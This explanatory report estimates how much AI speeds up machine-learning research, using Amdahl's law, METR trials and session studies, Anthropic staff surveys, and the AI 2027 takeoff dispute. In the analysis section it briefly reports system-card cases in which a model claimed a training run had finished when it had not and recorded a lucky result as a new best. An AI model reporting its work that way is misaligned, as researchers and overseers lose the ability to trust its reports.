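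Epoch rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. Epoch acknowledges the ratings are quite subjective and invites researchers to correct them.

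The list has no time weights, so the share of tasks AI can do isn't the share of working time it can do. If coding were divided into nine tasks and meetings counted as one, a job would look 90% automatable once AI could do all the coding, which implies a maximum speedup of 10x. If coding and meetings each took half the week, the maximum would actually be 2x. Epoch suggests using the list to survey researchers about the gains on each task, or to sort a company's internal AI usage logs. If researchers also reported how many hours each task used to take, the survey would supply both inputs to Amdahl's law, time shares and speedups, for the same set of tasks.

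Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduced measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing power. On the first measure, the R&D Automation Index, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude did the work under human supervision, much as in level 4 of Epoch's scale. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

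A percentage like this depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose AI leads 26 of a company's 100 tasks. Each of those 26 would take a person one hour, and each of the other 74 would take ten hours. AI then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 3% of the human hours. Weighting by computing power or importance would give different percentages.

Even if the index were weighted by human hours, the 26% could not serve as p. Better AI cannot change p, which is a share of time before AI, but the index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. The index also measures who leads the work, not how long it takes. Using 26% as the accelerated share, and assuming that everything Claude led took no time, would give a maximum overall speedup of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. That could be far too low, because Claude may greatly speed up coding on projects that people lead. It could also be too high, because people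 still spend time supervising the 26%, and some of it may be work that nobody would have done without AI.

The index may be more useful for tracking change within one company, if Anthropic keeps the tasks, weights and ratings consistent. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company and monitor measures like this one. With access comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessors, they could check the models' ratings against what researchers did and ask how long the same tasks took before Claude led them.

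## How much faster AI makes each activity

People rarely do the same piece of work both with and without AI, so researchers measuring the task speedup, g, have to estimate at least one of the two times. They have used randomised trials, records of coding sessions, and surveys. For coding, the results range from a slowdown with early-2025 tools to a speedup of nearly 12 times for one heavy user of coding agents in January 2026. None of these studies measured a separate speedup for debugging, analysis, reading or meetings.

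### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks people do with AI, so a difference in average time should come from the AI rather than the choice of tasks. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) timed 96 Google engineers on a complex task typical of a large company. It estimated that three AI features available in summer 2024 cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. A 21% cut means g is 1/0.79, or about 1.27.

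Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, wanted a more realistic test than an earlier experiment that had found a 56% speedup. They objected that its task, a very basic web server, was unlike most software work and probably resembled the models' training data. For METR's first trial, they recruited 16 experienced developers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed bugs to fix and features to add, and were then randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI for each one. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they couldn't appear more productive just by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces.

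The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so g was about 0.84. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts had predicted cuts of 38 to 39%.

The tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are long out of date, so 0.84 is no longer a sensible value for g. The trial still shows where the time went. Becker and colleagues labelled 84 hours of usable screen recordings and found that developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took 9% of their time, and waiting for it took 4%.

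The slowdown was probably due in part to the developers' familiarity with their projects and the size of the code, which averaged over a million lines. Becker and colleagues say their results are compatible with large speedups on small new projects or unfamiliar code. A researcher writing a new script for an experiment may therefore gain much more than one changing a large, mature training system.

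METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February 2026 that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). These estimates correspond to g of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include a small slowdown.

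METR considers these speedup estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI, and METR had reduced the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Leaving out such tasks, which have a g of 10, lowers the average. Another developer finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Some found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an agent was running.

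### Estimates from coding sessions

Using records of ordinary work avoids having to persuade people to give up AI. METR analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. A language model read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output by hand. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent, counting each ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents.

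The resulting factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13, allowing for uncertainty. The best estimates were between 2.1 and 6.3 for six people and 11.6 for the seventh, who averaged more than two main agents at once and used Claude Code for over 11 hours on a typical active day. Running several agents may produce real gains that the trials missed, since METR's first trial had developers complete tasks one at a time. It may also just produce more low-value work.

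METR treats the factors as soft upper bounds. The model's time estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates METR compared them with, but most were too long. Using an experienced engineer as the comparison also raises the factors, because staff usually do tasks they specialise in and would finish them sooner than that engineer. When several staff estimated their own time savings over a few days, all their answers were below the calculated factors.

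The factors also cover only the hours people chose to spend with Claude Code, and they probably used it where they expected it to help. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with a time saving of 4x and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the whole day is 2.5 times faster, not 4 times. For someone who spent half the day coding *before* AI, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of only 1.6.

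If we assume an eight-hour day and no speedup outside Claude Code, the same adjustment lowers the factors for six of METR's own staff from between 2.1 and 6.3 to between about 1.2 and 3.7. The person with the lowest factor used Claude Code for only about an hour and a quarter on active days.

### Why people report more speed than value

In a 2026 survey, METR asked 349 technical workers how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3x. It also asked three questions about the value of their work: how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The medians for these questions were between 1.4x and 2x.

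The gap makes sense if AI changes which tasks people do. METR (2026) distinguishes *uplift on old tasks*, the time saved on the work people would do without AI, from *uplift on new tasks*, the time saved on the work they choose once they have it. METR defines both mathematically. Suppose a task of type i takes a_i hours without AI and b_i hours with it, and a person does n_i such tasks before AI and m_i after. Then

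uplift on old tasks = Σ(n_i × a_i) / Σ(n_i × b_i)

uplift on new tasks = Σ(m_i × a_i) / Σ(m_i × b_i)

The first equation is Amdahl's law for many activities, with time shares from before AI. Value uplift should fall between the two. It is at least as high as the uplift on old tasks, because people can move their time towards work that AI has made faster. It is no higher than the uplift on new tasks, because some of the new work wasn't worth doing when it took longer.

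In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing four documents and the other half making four code changes. AI halves the time per code change, and the engineer makes eight in the same four hours. The old day's work would take six hours with AI, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes, it rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 1.41. If AI makes code changes five times faster, the uplifts are 1.67 for the old day's work, 2.24 for value and 3 for the new day's work.

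A "Cadillac task" is METR's term for something people do only because AI made it quick. Suppose an academic spends 10% of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI doesn't speed up the other 90%. The speed uplift is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9, although the website may add very little value. In METR's transcript study, work that one person wouldn't have done without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time to do their eight sampled code changes by hand.

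The ordering of the three measures assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their work accordingly. The first trial gives good reason to doubt this. If people hand work to AI because they wrongly believe it saves time, the uplift on new tasks could even be lower than on old ones. Still, a speed uplift of 3x with a value uplift of 1.4 to 2x is what we'd expect if people do many extra tasks of modest value.

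Both figures may be too high. Respondents from METR reported the smallest value gains of any group, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this is because they know how badly developers misjudged their speed in the first trial. METR also looked closely at seven people who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. For one of the value questions, the median answer was 1.3x for March 2025, 2x for March 2026 and 2.5x for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on memory, and the 2027 figure is a forecast.

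### Anthropic's surveys of its staff

The 132 staff whom Anthropic surveyed in August 2025 reported an average productivity gain of 50%, and recalled a gain of 20% a year earlier. The questionnaire asked how much more they got done in the same time, with answers in bands of 20 percentage points and a top band of "more than 100%", so the 14% of respondents in the top band could have doubled their output or increased it tenfold. Staff also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise, so the reported gains probably include some Cadillac tasks.

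In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This estimate excludes new kinds of projects but may include extra tasks within the existing kinds. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The answers varied widely, according to the model's system card.

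Anthropic's other staff surveys were smaller and covered whether AI could replace researchers, so they don't give a speedup. One of 18 people surveyed thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 people when it judged that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, could not easily automate such jobs.

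Answers of 3x or 4x describe a person's whole job, so they can't be used as g for coding. They are more useful as a check on the overall multiplier. The same is true of Kwa's inference, based on the growth in merged code, that coding agents alone more than doubled researcher uplift at Anthropic.

### Debugging, analysis, reading and meetings

Anthropic's August 2025 survey comes closest to giving separate figures for each activity, but respondents reported changes in their time using a five-point scale from "significant decrease" to "significant increase", which can't be converted into g. The answers also describe total time on each kind of task, so someone who fixes each bug in half the time but fixes twice as many would report no change, although their g for debugging is 2.

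*Debugging* was the most common daily use of Claude, reported by 55% of respondents. Anthropic has since described an incident in which a routine upgrade crashed tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found the setting responsible in about two hours, a task that would normally have taken two to three days. With eight-hour days, that is a speedup of 8 to 12 times. But Anthropic chose this incident as an example of success, and some staff in the survey had lost time cleaning up Claude's code.

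For *analysis*, the nearest category is data science, which includes making charts. Charts are often quick to check, but conclusions about an experiment are harder to check. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card describes a case in which the model mistook a training run's target for its progress so far and reported that the run had finished. In another, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. A researcher who has to catch such errors will save less time than the speed of the first draft suggests.

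The evidence on how much AI speeds up *reading* is only indirect. In Anthropic's survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand code, and developers in METR's first trial spent a smaller share of their time reading and searching when they had AI. Neither result shows how much faster anyone understood the same material or covers research papers separately.

There is no estimate for *meetings*. One Anthropic engineer said that what used to be a couple of weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising could become a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues. Most of that saving is probably calendar time rather than hours spent in meetings.

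Analysing more sessions would help, but the results would still be hard to apply to a whole activity. METR makes this point about an estimate that Claude cuts the time for certain work tasks by 80%. A person may translate one paragraph five times faster with Claude without being five times faster at every translation they used to do. Similarly, people probably give AI the bugs it can fix quickly, so a speedup measured on those bugs would overstate the speedup for debugging in general.

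### Ranges for the calculation

The ranges below are for early 2026. Only the coding range is based on estimates of time saved, and the others are assumptions to test.

| Activity | Range for g | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1.2 to 6 | The low end is close to the result for returning developers in METR's second trial. The high end is close to the highest factor among six of the seven people in its transcript study. |
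| Debugging | 1 to the value used for coding | Some bugs go much faster, but AI-written code also creates debugging work. |
| Analysis | 1 to 2 | If plots and tables take half the time and AI reduces that to nothing, g is 2. |
| Reading | 1 to 2 | AI can explain code and summarise papers, but nobody has measured the time saved. |
| Meetings | 1 | No estimate exists. |
| Waiting on runs | 1 | Faster work by the researcher doesn't shorten a run. |

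A middle value of about 3 seems reasonable for coding, because the trial result is probably too low and the factors estimated from transcripts are probably too high. A value of 10 is worth testing for people who run several agents at once. The range may already be too low for staff at frontier companies. Anthropic's staff had a 76% success rate with Claude Code on their most open-ended tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points higher than six months earlier.

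## From time shares to an overall multiplier

Nobody has published time shares and task speedups for the same group of machine learning researchers, so any overall multiplier has to combine figures from different people. The illustrative example below uses time shares that are plausible for a researcher who writes a lot of code but don't come from a survey. Its speedups lie within the ranges for early 2026, and the resulting overall speedup is 1.80x.

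### An illustrative week

The researcher worked 40 hours a week before AI. The last column shows how long the same work takes with it.

| Activity | Time share before AI (p) | Hours before AI | Task speedup (g) | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 12 | 5 | 2.40 |
| Debugging | 20% | 8 | 2.5 | 3.20 |
| Waiting on runs | 15% | 6 | 1 | 6.00 |
| Analysis | 10% | 4 | 1.5 | 2.67 |
| Reading | 10% | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
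| Meetings | 15% | 6 | 1 | 6.00 |
| Total | 100% | 40 | | 22.27 |

Dividing 40 by 22.27 gives 1.80. An ordinary average of the speedups, weighted by the same shares, would give 2.65.

If AI wrote all the code instantly, the researcher would save only the 2.4 hours still spent on coding, and the speedup would rise to 2.01x. Instant coding and debugging together would give 2.40x. Waiting and meetings limit the speedup to 3.33x even if the other four activities take no time. Halving the time in meetings instead would give 2.08x, slightly more than instant coding.

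The result also depends heavily on the speedups. With the same shares, the lowest values in the early-2026 ranges give 1.05x and the highest give 2.07x. Most of this gap comes from coding and debugging, which took half the old week.

Adding up hours also assumes that the researcher does one thing at a time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on using AI to design computer hardware, warns that real workflows aren't serial, and that their length depends on the longest chain of dependent steps, competition for resources, and when people are available. Suppose the researcher did 4 of the 12 coding hours during a run whose result they needed before going further. Finishing that code sooner would only leave them waiting longer for the run, so 3.2 of the saved hours no longer count and the speedup falls to 1.57x.

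### Checking what AI produces

People often estimate a task speedup from how quickly AI produces the code and leave out the time spent checking it. Suppose the speedups of 5 and 2.5 leave out checking, and the researcher spends an extra 4 hours a week, 10% of the old week, reviewing AI output. The total rises to 26.27 hours, and the overall speedup falls from 1.80x to 1.52x.

If all the checking is of code, coding and debugging together now take 9.6 hours instead of 5.6. They took 20 hours before AI, so their combined speedup falls from 3.6x to 2.1x. The four hours of checking also lower the ceiling from 3.33x to 2.5x, because they remain even if AI does its part instantly. A faster model reduces them only if it is also more reliable or makes its work easier to check.

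Four hours of checking may be a high estimate. That is 15% of the new, shorter working time, whereas developers in METR's first trial spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. But agents now write far more of the code than the early-2025 tools in that trial did, so there is more to check.

### Time shares recorded after AI arrived

A company that starts logging its researchers' time today will record different shares. In the example, coding has fallen from 30% of the week to 10.8%, while waiting and meetings have each risen from 15% to 26.9%. The table shows the results of dividing the new shares (s) by the task speedups, as in Amdahl's formula, and of multiplying them instead.

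| Activity | Share before AI (p) | Share with AI (s) | g | s / g | s × g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 30% | 10.8% | 5 | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Debugging | 20% | 14.4% | 2.5 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Waiting on runs | 15% | 26.9% | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Analysis | 10% | 12.0% | 1.5 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Reading | 10% | 9.0% | 2 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Meetings | 15% | 26.9% | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 0.74 | 1.80 |

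Using the new shares in Amdahl's formula gives 1/0.74, or 1.35x. This is too low because AI has already shrunk the share of time spent coding, and the formula shrinks it again. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) specifies that each weight must be a fraction of the *original* running time.

The correct rule for shares recorded with AI is their weighted average:

speedup = Σ(s_i × g_i)

To see why, let T be the time the work takes with AI as a fraction of the time it took before. Activity i now takes p_i/g_i of the old week, so its new share is s_i = (p_i/g_i)/T, and multiplying by g_i gives p_i/T. Since the old shares add up to one, these products add up to 1/T, which is the overall speedup and is again 1.80x in the example. Dividing each product in the last column by the total gives the old shares, so a company that knows its task speedups can also work out how its researchers split their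 time before AI.

This rule is more sensitive to errors in the speedup. Suppose someone thinks coding is ten times faster when it is really five times faster. With the old shares, the calculated multiplier rises only from 1.80x to 1.90x. With the new shares, it rises to 2.34x, because the rule implies that the 2.4 hours of coding would have taken 24 hours by hand, not 12. If people have also taken on extra tasks because AI made them quick, the rule gives what METR calls uplift on new tasks.

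### What the published shares imply

Three published percentages invite the calculation 1/(1 − p). They measure different things, and each gives a valid ceiling only under its own conditions.

| Share | What it describes | Ceiling | Multiplier at g = 5 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Coding, as guessed by Kwa | 2x | 1.67x | The share describes the week before AI, and only coding gets faster |
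| 60% | Working time one of Owen's participants thought an agent could take over | 2.5x | 1.92x | The other 40% stays the same, and other researchers have similar weeks |
| 26% | AI research and development that Claude led at Anthropic in August 2026 | 1.35x | 1.26x | The share measures pre-AI human hours, and AI doesn't speed up the other 74% |

The first two rows are reasonable uses of the formula with uncertain inputs. The third probably isn't, because neither of its conditions is likely to hold. The three ceilings don't limit what AI can do for research in general, since a tool that also speeds up analysis or reading reduces the share of work left at its original speed. *Between Spark and Silicon* calculates that making a step that takes 20% of a project 20 times faster speeds up the whole project only 1.235x, and adds that this argues against a faulty extrapolation, "not against broad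 AI productivity gains".

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses the ceiling as the overall multiplier. The two are equal only if the automated tasks take almost no time, as the model assumes. It also assumes that AI could automate between 25% and 50% of AI research and development tasks in January 2026, which gives a multiplier of 1.33x to 2x. If AI made those tasks only five times faster (g = 5), the range would be 1.25x to 1.67x. The 25% and 50% are educated guesses, based partly on other forecasting models and on asking around.

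The formula can also test claims about a person's whole output. When Anthropic polled its research staff in March 2026, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain. If AI makes every activity it helps with five times faster, a fourfold overall speedup requires that the activities it doesn't help with take up at most 6% of the time, or two and a half hours of a 40-hour week. Most researchers probably spend longer than that in meetings. So either the task speedups are much higher than fivefold, or people have taken on extra work that AI does quickly, or they overestimated their gains.

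### How much the remainder matters

Suppose AI makes everything outside the remainder ten times faster. The overall multiplier is then

S = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/g)

with g = 10. The last column of the table shows how far the multiplier moves if a survey has measured the remainder five percentage points too high or too low.

| Remainder (r) | Multiplier at g = 10 | Ceiling | Multiplier if r is off by five points |
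|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.82x | 2x | 1.68x to 1.98x |
| 30% | 2.70x | 3.33x | 2.41x to 3.08x |
| 20% | 3.57x | 5x | 3.08x to 4.26x |
| 10% | 5.26x | 10x | 4.26x to 6.90x |
| 5% | 6.90x | 20x | 5.26x to 10x |

The derivative of S with respect to r explains the pattern. The denominator, r + (1 − r)/g, grows by 1 − 1/g for each unit of r, and S is one divided by it, so

dS/dr = −S² × (1 − 1/g)

The effect of a small error in r therefore grows with the square of the multiplier, S. At r = 50%, an error of five percentage points changes S by about 0.15. At r = 10%, the same error changes S by about 1.25, more than eight times as much.

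Five percentage points of the old 40-hour week is 2 hours. Moving those hours from accelerated to unaccelerated work adds 1.8 hours to the new total, whatever the remainder is. That makes the work take 8% longer with a remainder of 50%, where the new total was 22 hours, and 24% longer with a remainder of 10%, where it was 7.6 hours.

The effect of a survey error also depends on which activities it mixes up. In the six-activity example, moving two hours from debugging to coding raises the multiplier only from 1.80x to 1.83x, because AI speeds up both. Moving two hours from coding to meetings lowers it to 1.68x. Poor data on how coding time divides between writing and fixing programs is therefore a fairly small problem for this calculation, but a bigger one is poor data on meetings and waiting, which existing surveys cover least.

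A rough survey is good enough to estimate multipliers around 2x. Forecasting 10x or more requires knowing, to within a percentage point or so, what share of research time AI doesn't speed up. No existing source comes close to that precision. The forecast also requires predicting how that share will change as AI improves.

METR's timelines model predicts that the share of automated tasks will follow an S-shaped curve as effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) grows. If multiplying effective compute by some factor raises the share from 50% to 73%, multiplying by the same factor again raises it to 88%, and a third time to 95%. The corresponding ceilings on overall speedup are 2x, 3.7x, 8.4x and 21x. Each step adds fewer percentage points than the last, but the second and third steps each more than double the ceiling. The model's guessed parameter values imply that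 one step needs between about 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute, so the timing is very uncertain.

The model also assumes that AI never automates all of the work. In its median forecast, the automated share passes 99% in 2032, when the ceiling on the overall speedup would be 100x. METR describes the assumption of incomplete automation as deliberately conservative, and contrasts it with a model by the AI Futures Project (the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*) in which sufficiently capable AI automates all coding.

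### The dispute over AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI research accelerates until it produces superintelligence within a few years. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate how fast software progress would be at four milestones. Their multiplier is the number of weeks researchers would need, using no AI newer than 2024, to match one week of progress with newer AI, while computing power for training stays almost fixed. This makes it a kind of overall research speedup rather than researcher uplift. If it is treated as the speedup of a fixed list of tasks, each multiplier gives an upper limit on the remainder.

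| Milestone | Forecast multiplier | Largest possible remainder | Hours or minutes in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 20% | 8 hours |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 4% | 1.6 hours |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 0.4% | About 10 minutes |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000x | 0.05% | Just over 1 minute |

These limits assume that the accelerated work takes no time. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher as one that does the best human researcher's job 30 times faster. If the accelerated work still takes a thirtieth of its old time, an overall speedup of 25x is possible only if the unaccelerated work made up at most 0.7% of the original time, or about 17 minutes a week.

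*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues that such speedups are possible only if AI accelerates nearly every detail of research and development. A simple cycle of designing, running and analysing experiments leaves out activities such as collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of these will be harder to automate than others. The author thinks Amdahl's law often starts to matter when people try to make a system just twice as fast, so a forecast of 2,000x is "pricing to perfection".

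Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is partly true but deny that the speed of today's subtasks limits the whole process. If researchers lack human-made data, for example, AI may generate a substitute. Better choices of experiment can also make up for slow implementation. The post's author answers that choosing experiments is an advanced skill, which AI will probably acquire well after it learns to run them. If so, better choices can't compensate for bottlenecks early in the acceleration.

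A commenter replied differently, citing the forecast's definitions of its milestones. A superhuman coder must beat all research engineers at every pure engineering task, and a superhuman AI researcher must beat all human researchers at whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck. By definition, no hard-to-automate activity remains once the second milestone is reached. One of the forecasters thought this slightly too strong, since the AI could be a little worse than humans at a few activities and still do the whole job 30 times faster.

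The commenter also used the example of 200 research activities to argue against the post. If AI is no better than people at ten of them, which make up 1% of the work, but does them 30 times faster, they take 0.01/30 of the original total time, and the ceiling is 3,000x instead of 100x. The post's author objected that speed doesn't help when the output is unusable, and that many fast AIs with poor judgement about experiments might be worth little. That is true, but such an AI would not meet the definition of a superhuman AI researcher.

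After the author conceded misunderstanding the milestones, the disagreement moved to how long it would take to build an AI that meets such a broad definition. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher. If it isn't, they estimate that people working without AI help would need about four more years to build one, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. The author agreed that the real objection was probably to this estimate or to the multiplier for the superhuman coder.

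The reply seems right about the later milestones, but it sets the remainder to zero by definition, so it is no evidence that AI will reach them soon. Amdahl's law still matters for the superhuman coder, which automates only engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose it makes coding about 100 times faster and acknowledge that waiting for experiments, discussing results and planning the next step then become bottlenecks. In the six-activity week, making only coding and debugging 100 times faster gives an overall speedup of 1.98x, well short of 5x.

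They reach 5x by a different route, multiplying rough guesses about how cheap, fast coding would let a company use its computers better:

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating computing power on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Finding ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs earlier and wasting fewer runs | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
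| Blind spots shared by identical copies of one AI | 0.8 to 1 |

The product is about 5.8, rounded down to 5. The largest factor comes from chips that sit idle, or do less important work, while a team writes code. Giving the top team all of a company's computing power instead of a fifth might make it only 1.5 times faster today, but five times faster if coding were almost instant. Shifting computing power this way could plausibly avoid some of the waiting, but the estimate depends on guesses about how laboratories would reorganise, and the factors may overlap.

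At the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, multiplying a similar list of factors gave 417x, which Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought too high. They preferred two estimates that drew on small surveys, 26x and 24x. To reach 250x, they used answers from eight current and former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind about research taste, or judgement about which experiments to run and what they show. The median answer implied that a company would progress 3.25 times faster if all its researchers had the best person's taste rather than the median person's. Two such jumps make progress about ten times faster. Most of the increase from 25x to 250x therefore comes from better judgement, and a calculation of hours saved can't confirm or rule out that gain.

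The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model did, in significant part because the project now expects smaller speedups before that point. Work that AI doesn't accelerate matters most during this period. The post suggests tracking the period by measuring what share of research tasks AI speeds up by 1.1x, 1.5x or 2x. A modest gain across a steadily widening range of tasks would support the forecast better than a huge gain in coding alone.

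### The novelty bottleneck

Liang proposed the *novelty bottleneck* model in March 2026 to describe the work that stays with people while they direct AI agents. It divides a task into E small decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify them. Verifying, correcting and dividing up the work cost another c_v, c_c and c_d units of effort per decision. Total human effort is

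H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Liang counts the effort without an agent as one unit per decision, so the speedup in human effort is 1/(ν + c_v + c_c + c_d), where ν is the novel fraction and the other terms are the effort per decision spent checking, correcting and dividing up the work. If those three terms are zero, the speedup is 1/ν, which is Amdahl's law with the novel fraction as the part that isn't sped up. Liang uses this version to interpret a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% consists of insights that build on each other, the maximum speedup is about 10x, so a century of progress would take at least about a decade.

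Other human work, such as verifying decisions and correcting errors, can keep the speedup far below that ceiling. In one of Liang's simulations, 10% of decisions are novel, and the agent is right on 95% of routine decisions and 30% of novel ones. Verifying a decision takes 0.05 units of human effort, and correcting an error takes 2. The total is 0.377 units per decision, most of it spent correcting errors, so the speedup is about 2.7x instead of 10x.

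A more reliable agent does slightly better even when 30% of decisions are novel. It gets 99% of routine decisions and 70% of novel ones right, and catches 80% of its own errors. Human effort is 0.360 units per decision, so the speedup is about 2.8x, close to the ceiling of 3.3x. With the less reliable agent and 80% novel decisions, effort rises to 1.99 units, about twice that of working by hand. Liang chose these numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate anyone's actual speedup, but they show why an agent's reliability can matter as much as the share of work it takes on.

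The novel fraction also counts decisions, whereas Amdahl's law requires a share of time. If 10% of decisions are novel but each takes four times as long as a routine one, they fill 31% of the time, which limits the overall speedup to 3.25x. Novel decisions seem likely to be slower in research, where deciding what an odd result means can take longer than writing several routine functions.

Liang's more distinctive claim is that human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task until the agent can handle all of it. Better agents reduce the effort per decision, but a project twice as large still needs twice as much human effort. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is built into the assumptions, and that the prediction most likely to be wrong is that effort is either proportional to task size or almost zero. Effort could fall in between, because automated tests can reduce the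 checking and one high-level instruction can settle many smaller decisions. Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail because agents learn during a task, so that decisions that are new at the start become routine by the end.

The model conflicts less with the later milestones of *AI 2027* than it might seem. Liang argues that more agents can't speed up a chain of insights in which each depends on the last, but accepts that an AI thinking 100 times faster than a person could work through a year of such insights in a few days. The commenter on the Amdahl post relied on the same kind of speed. A superhuman AI researcher would make the novel decisions itself, whereas Liang assumes that people already know what they want and have to tell the agent. The model excludes AI that pursues its own goals.

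## Why time share and contribution to progress can differ

The calculations so far count an hour of coding the same as an hour spent deciding what to code. This is reasonable if researchers divide their time well and AI's speedups are small. With large speedups, the result also depends on how well extra coding can substitute for deciding what to code. For someone who spent half the week coding and now codes ten times faster, plausible assumptions about this substitution give overall speedups from 1.82x to 5.5x.

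### When an hour is the right weight

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them coding. If one more hour of coding would produce more progress than the last hour of analysis, they should move hours from analysis to coding until the last hour of each produces the same amount of progress.

A tool that makes coding 1% faster frees about 0.2 of the 20 hours spent on coding. An extra hour is worth the same everywhere, so it doesn't matter how the researcher spends the freed time. If output is proportional to total hours, 0.2 extra hours in 40 raise it by 0.5%, which is the time share (p = 50%) times the speedup (g − 1 = 1%). This argument doesn't depend on how well coding substitutes for other work, so for small speedups the gain is about p × (g − 1) for any moderate value of σ, the elasticity of substitution.

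Economists call the general version of this result Hulten's theorem. In an efficient economy, a small productivity gain at one producer raises total productivity by that gain times the producer's sales as a share of GDP (Baqaee and Farhi, 2017, *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*). This is because, as in the researcher's case, resources are already where they are most valuable, so rearranging them slightly adds almost nothing. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of the theorem to estimate AI's effect on GDP from the share of tasks it affects and the average cost saving.

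The theorem can be badly wrong for large changes. Baqaee and Farhi give the example of Walmart and electricity production, which each have sales of around 4% of American GDP. The theorem implies that equal disruptions to the two would do equal damage, which is hard to believe for large disruptions. Allowing for nonlinear effects raises their estimate of the 1970s oil shocks' impact on world output from 0.23% to 0.61%. Similarly, a researcher might spend equal time cleaning data and preparing slides. Doing either 1% faster is worth the same, but the project needs usable data far more than it needs slides.

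### A formula for larger speedups

Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, derives a formula for speedups of any size by assuming that people divide their time in the best way both before and after AI. Kwa uses the same formula for researcher uplift:

U = [p·g^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

To derive it, let c be the amount of coding and o the amount of other work, each relative to its level before AI, so that both start at 1. Suppose the value of the two together is

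Y = [p·c^ρ + (1 − p)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Once an hour of coding produces g times as much, the last hour of coding and the last hour of other work are equally valuable when c = g^σ × o. Producing these amounts takes p·c/g + (1 − p)·o of a working week, which equals o × [p·g^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]. Setting this equal to one week and solving gives o, and substituting c and o into Y gives the formula for U.

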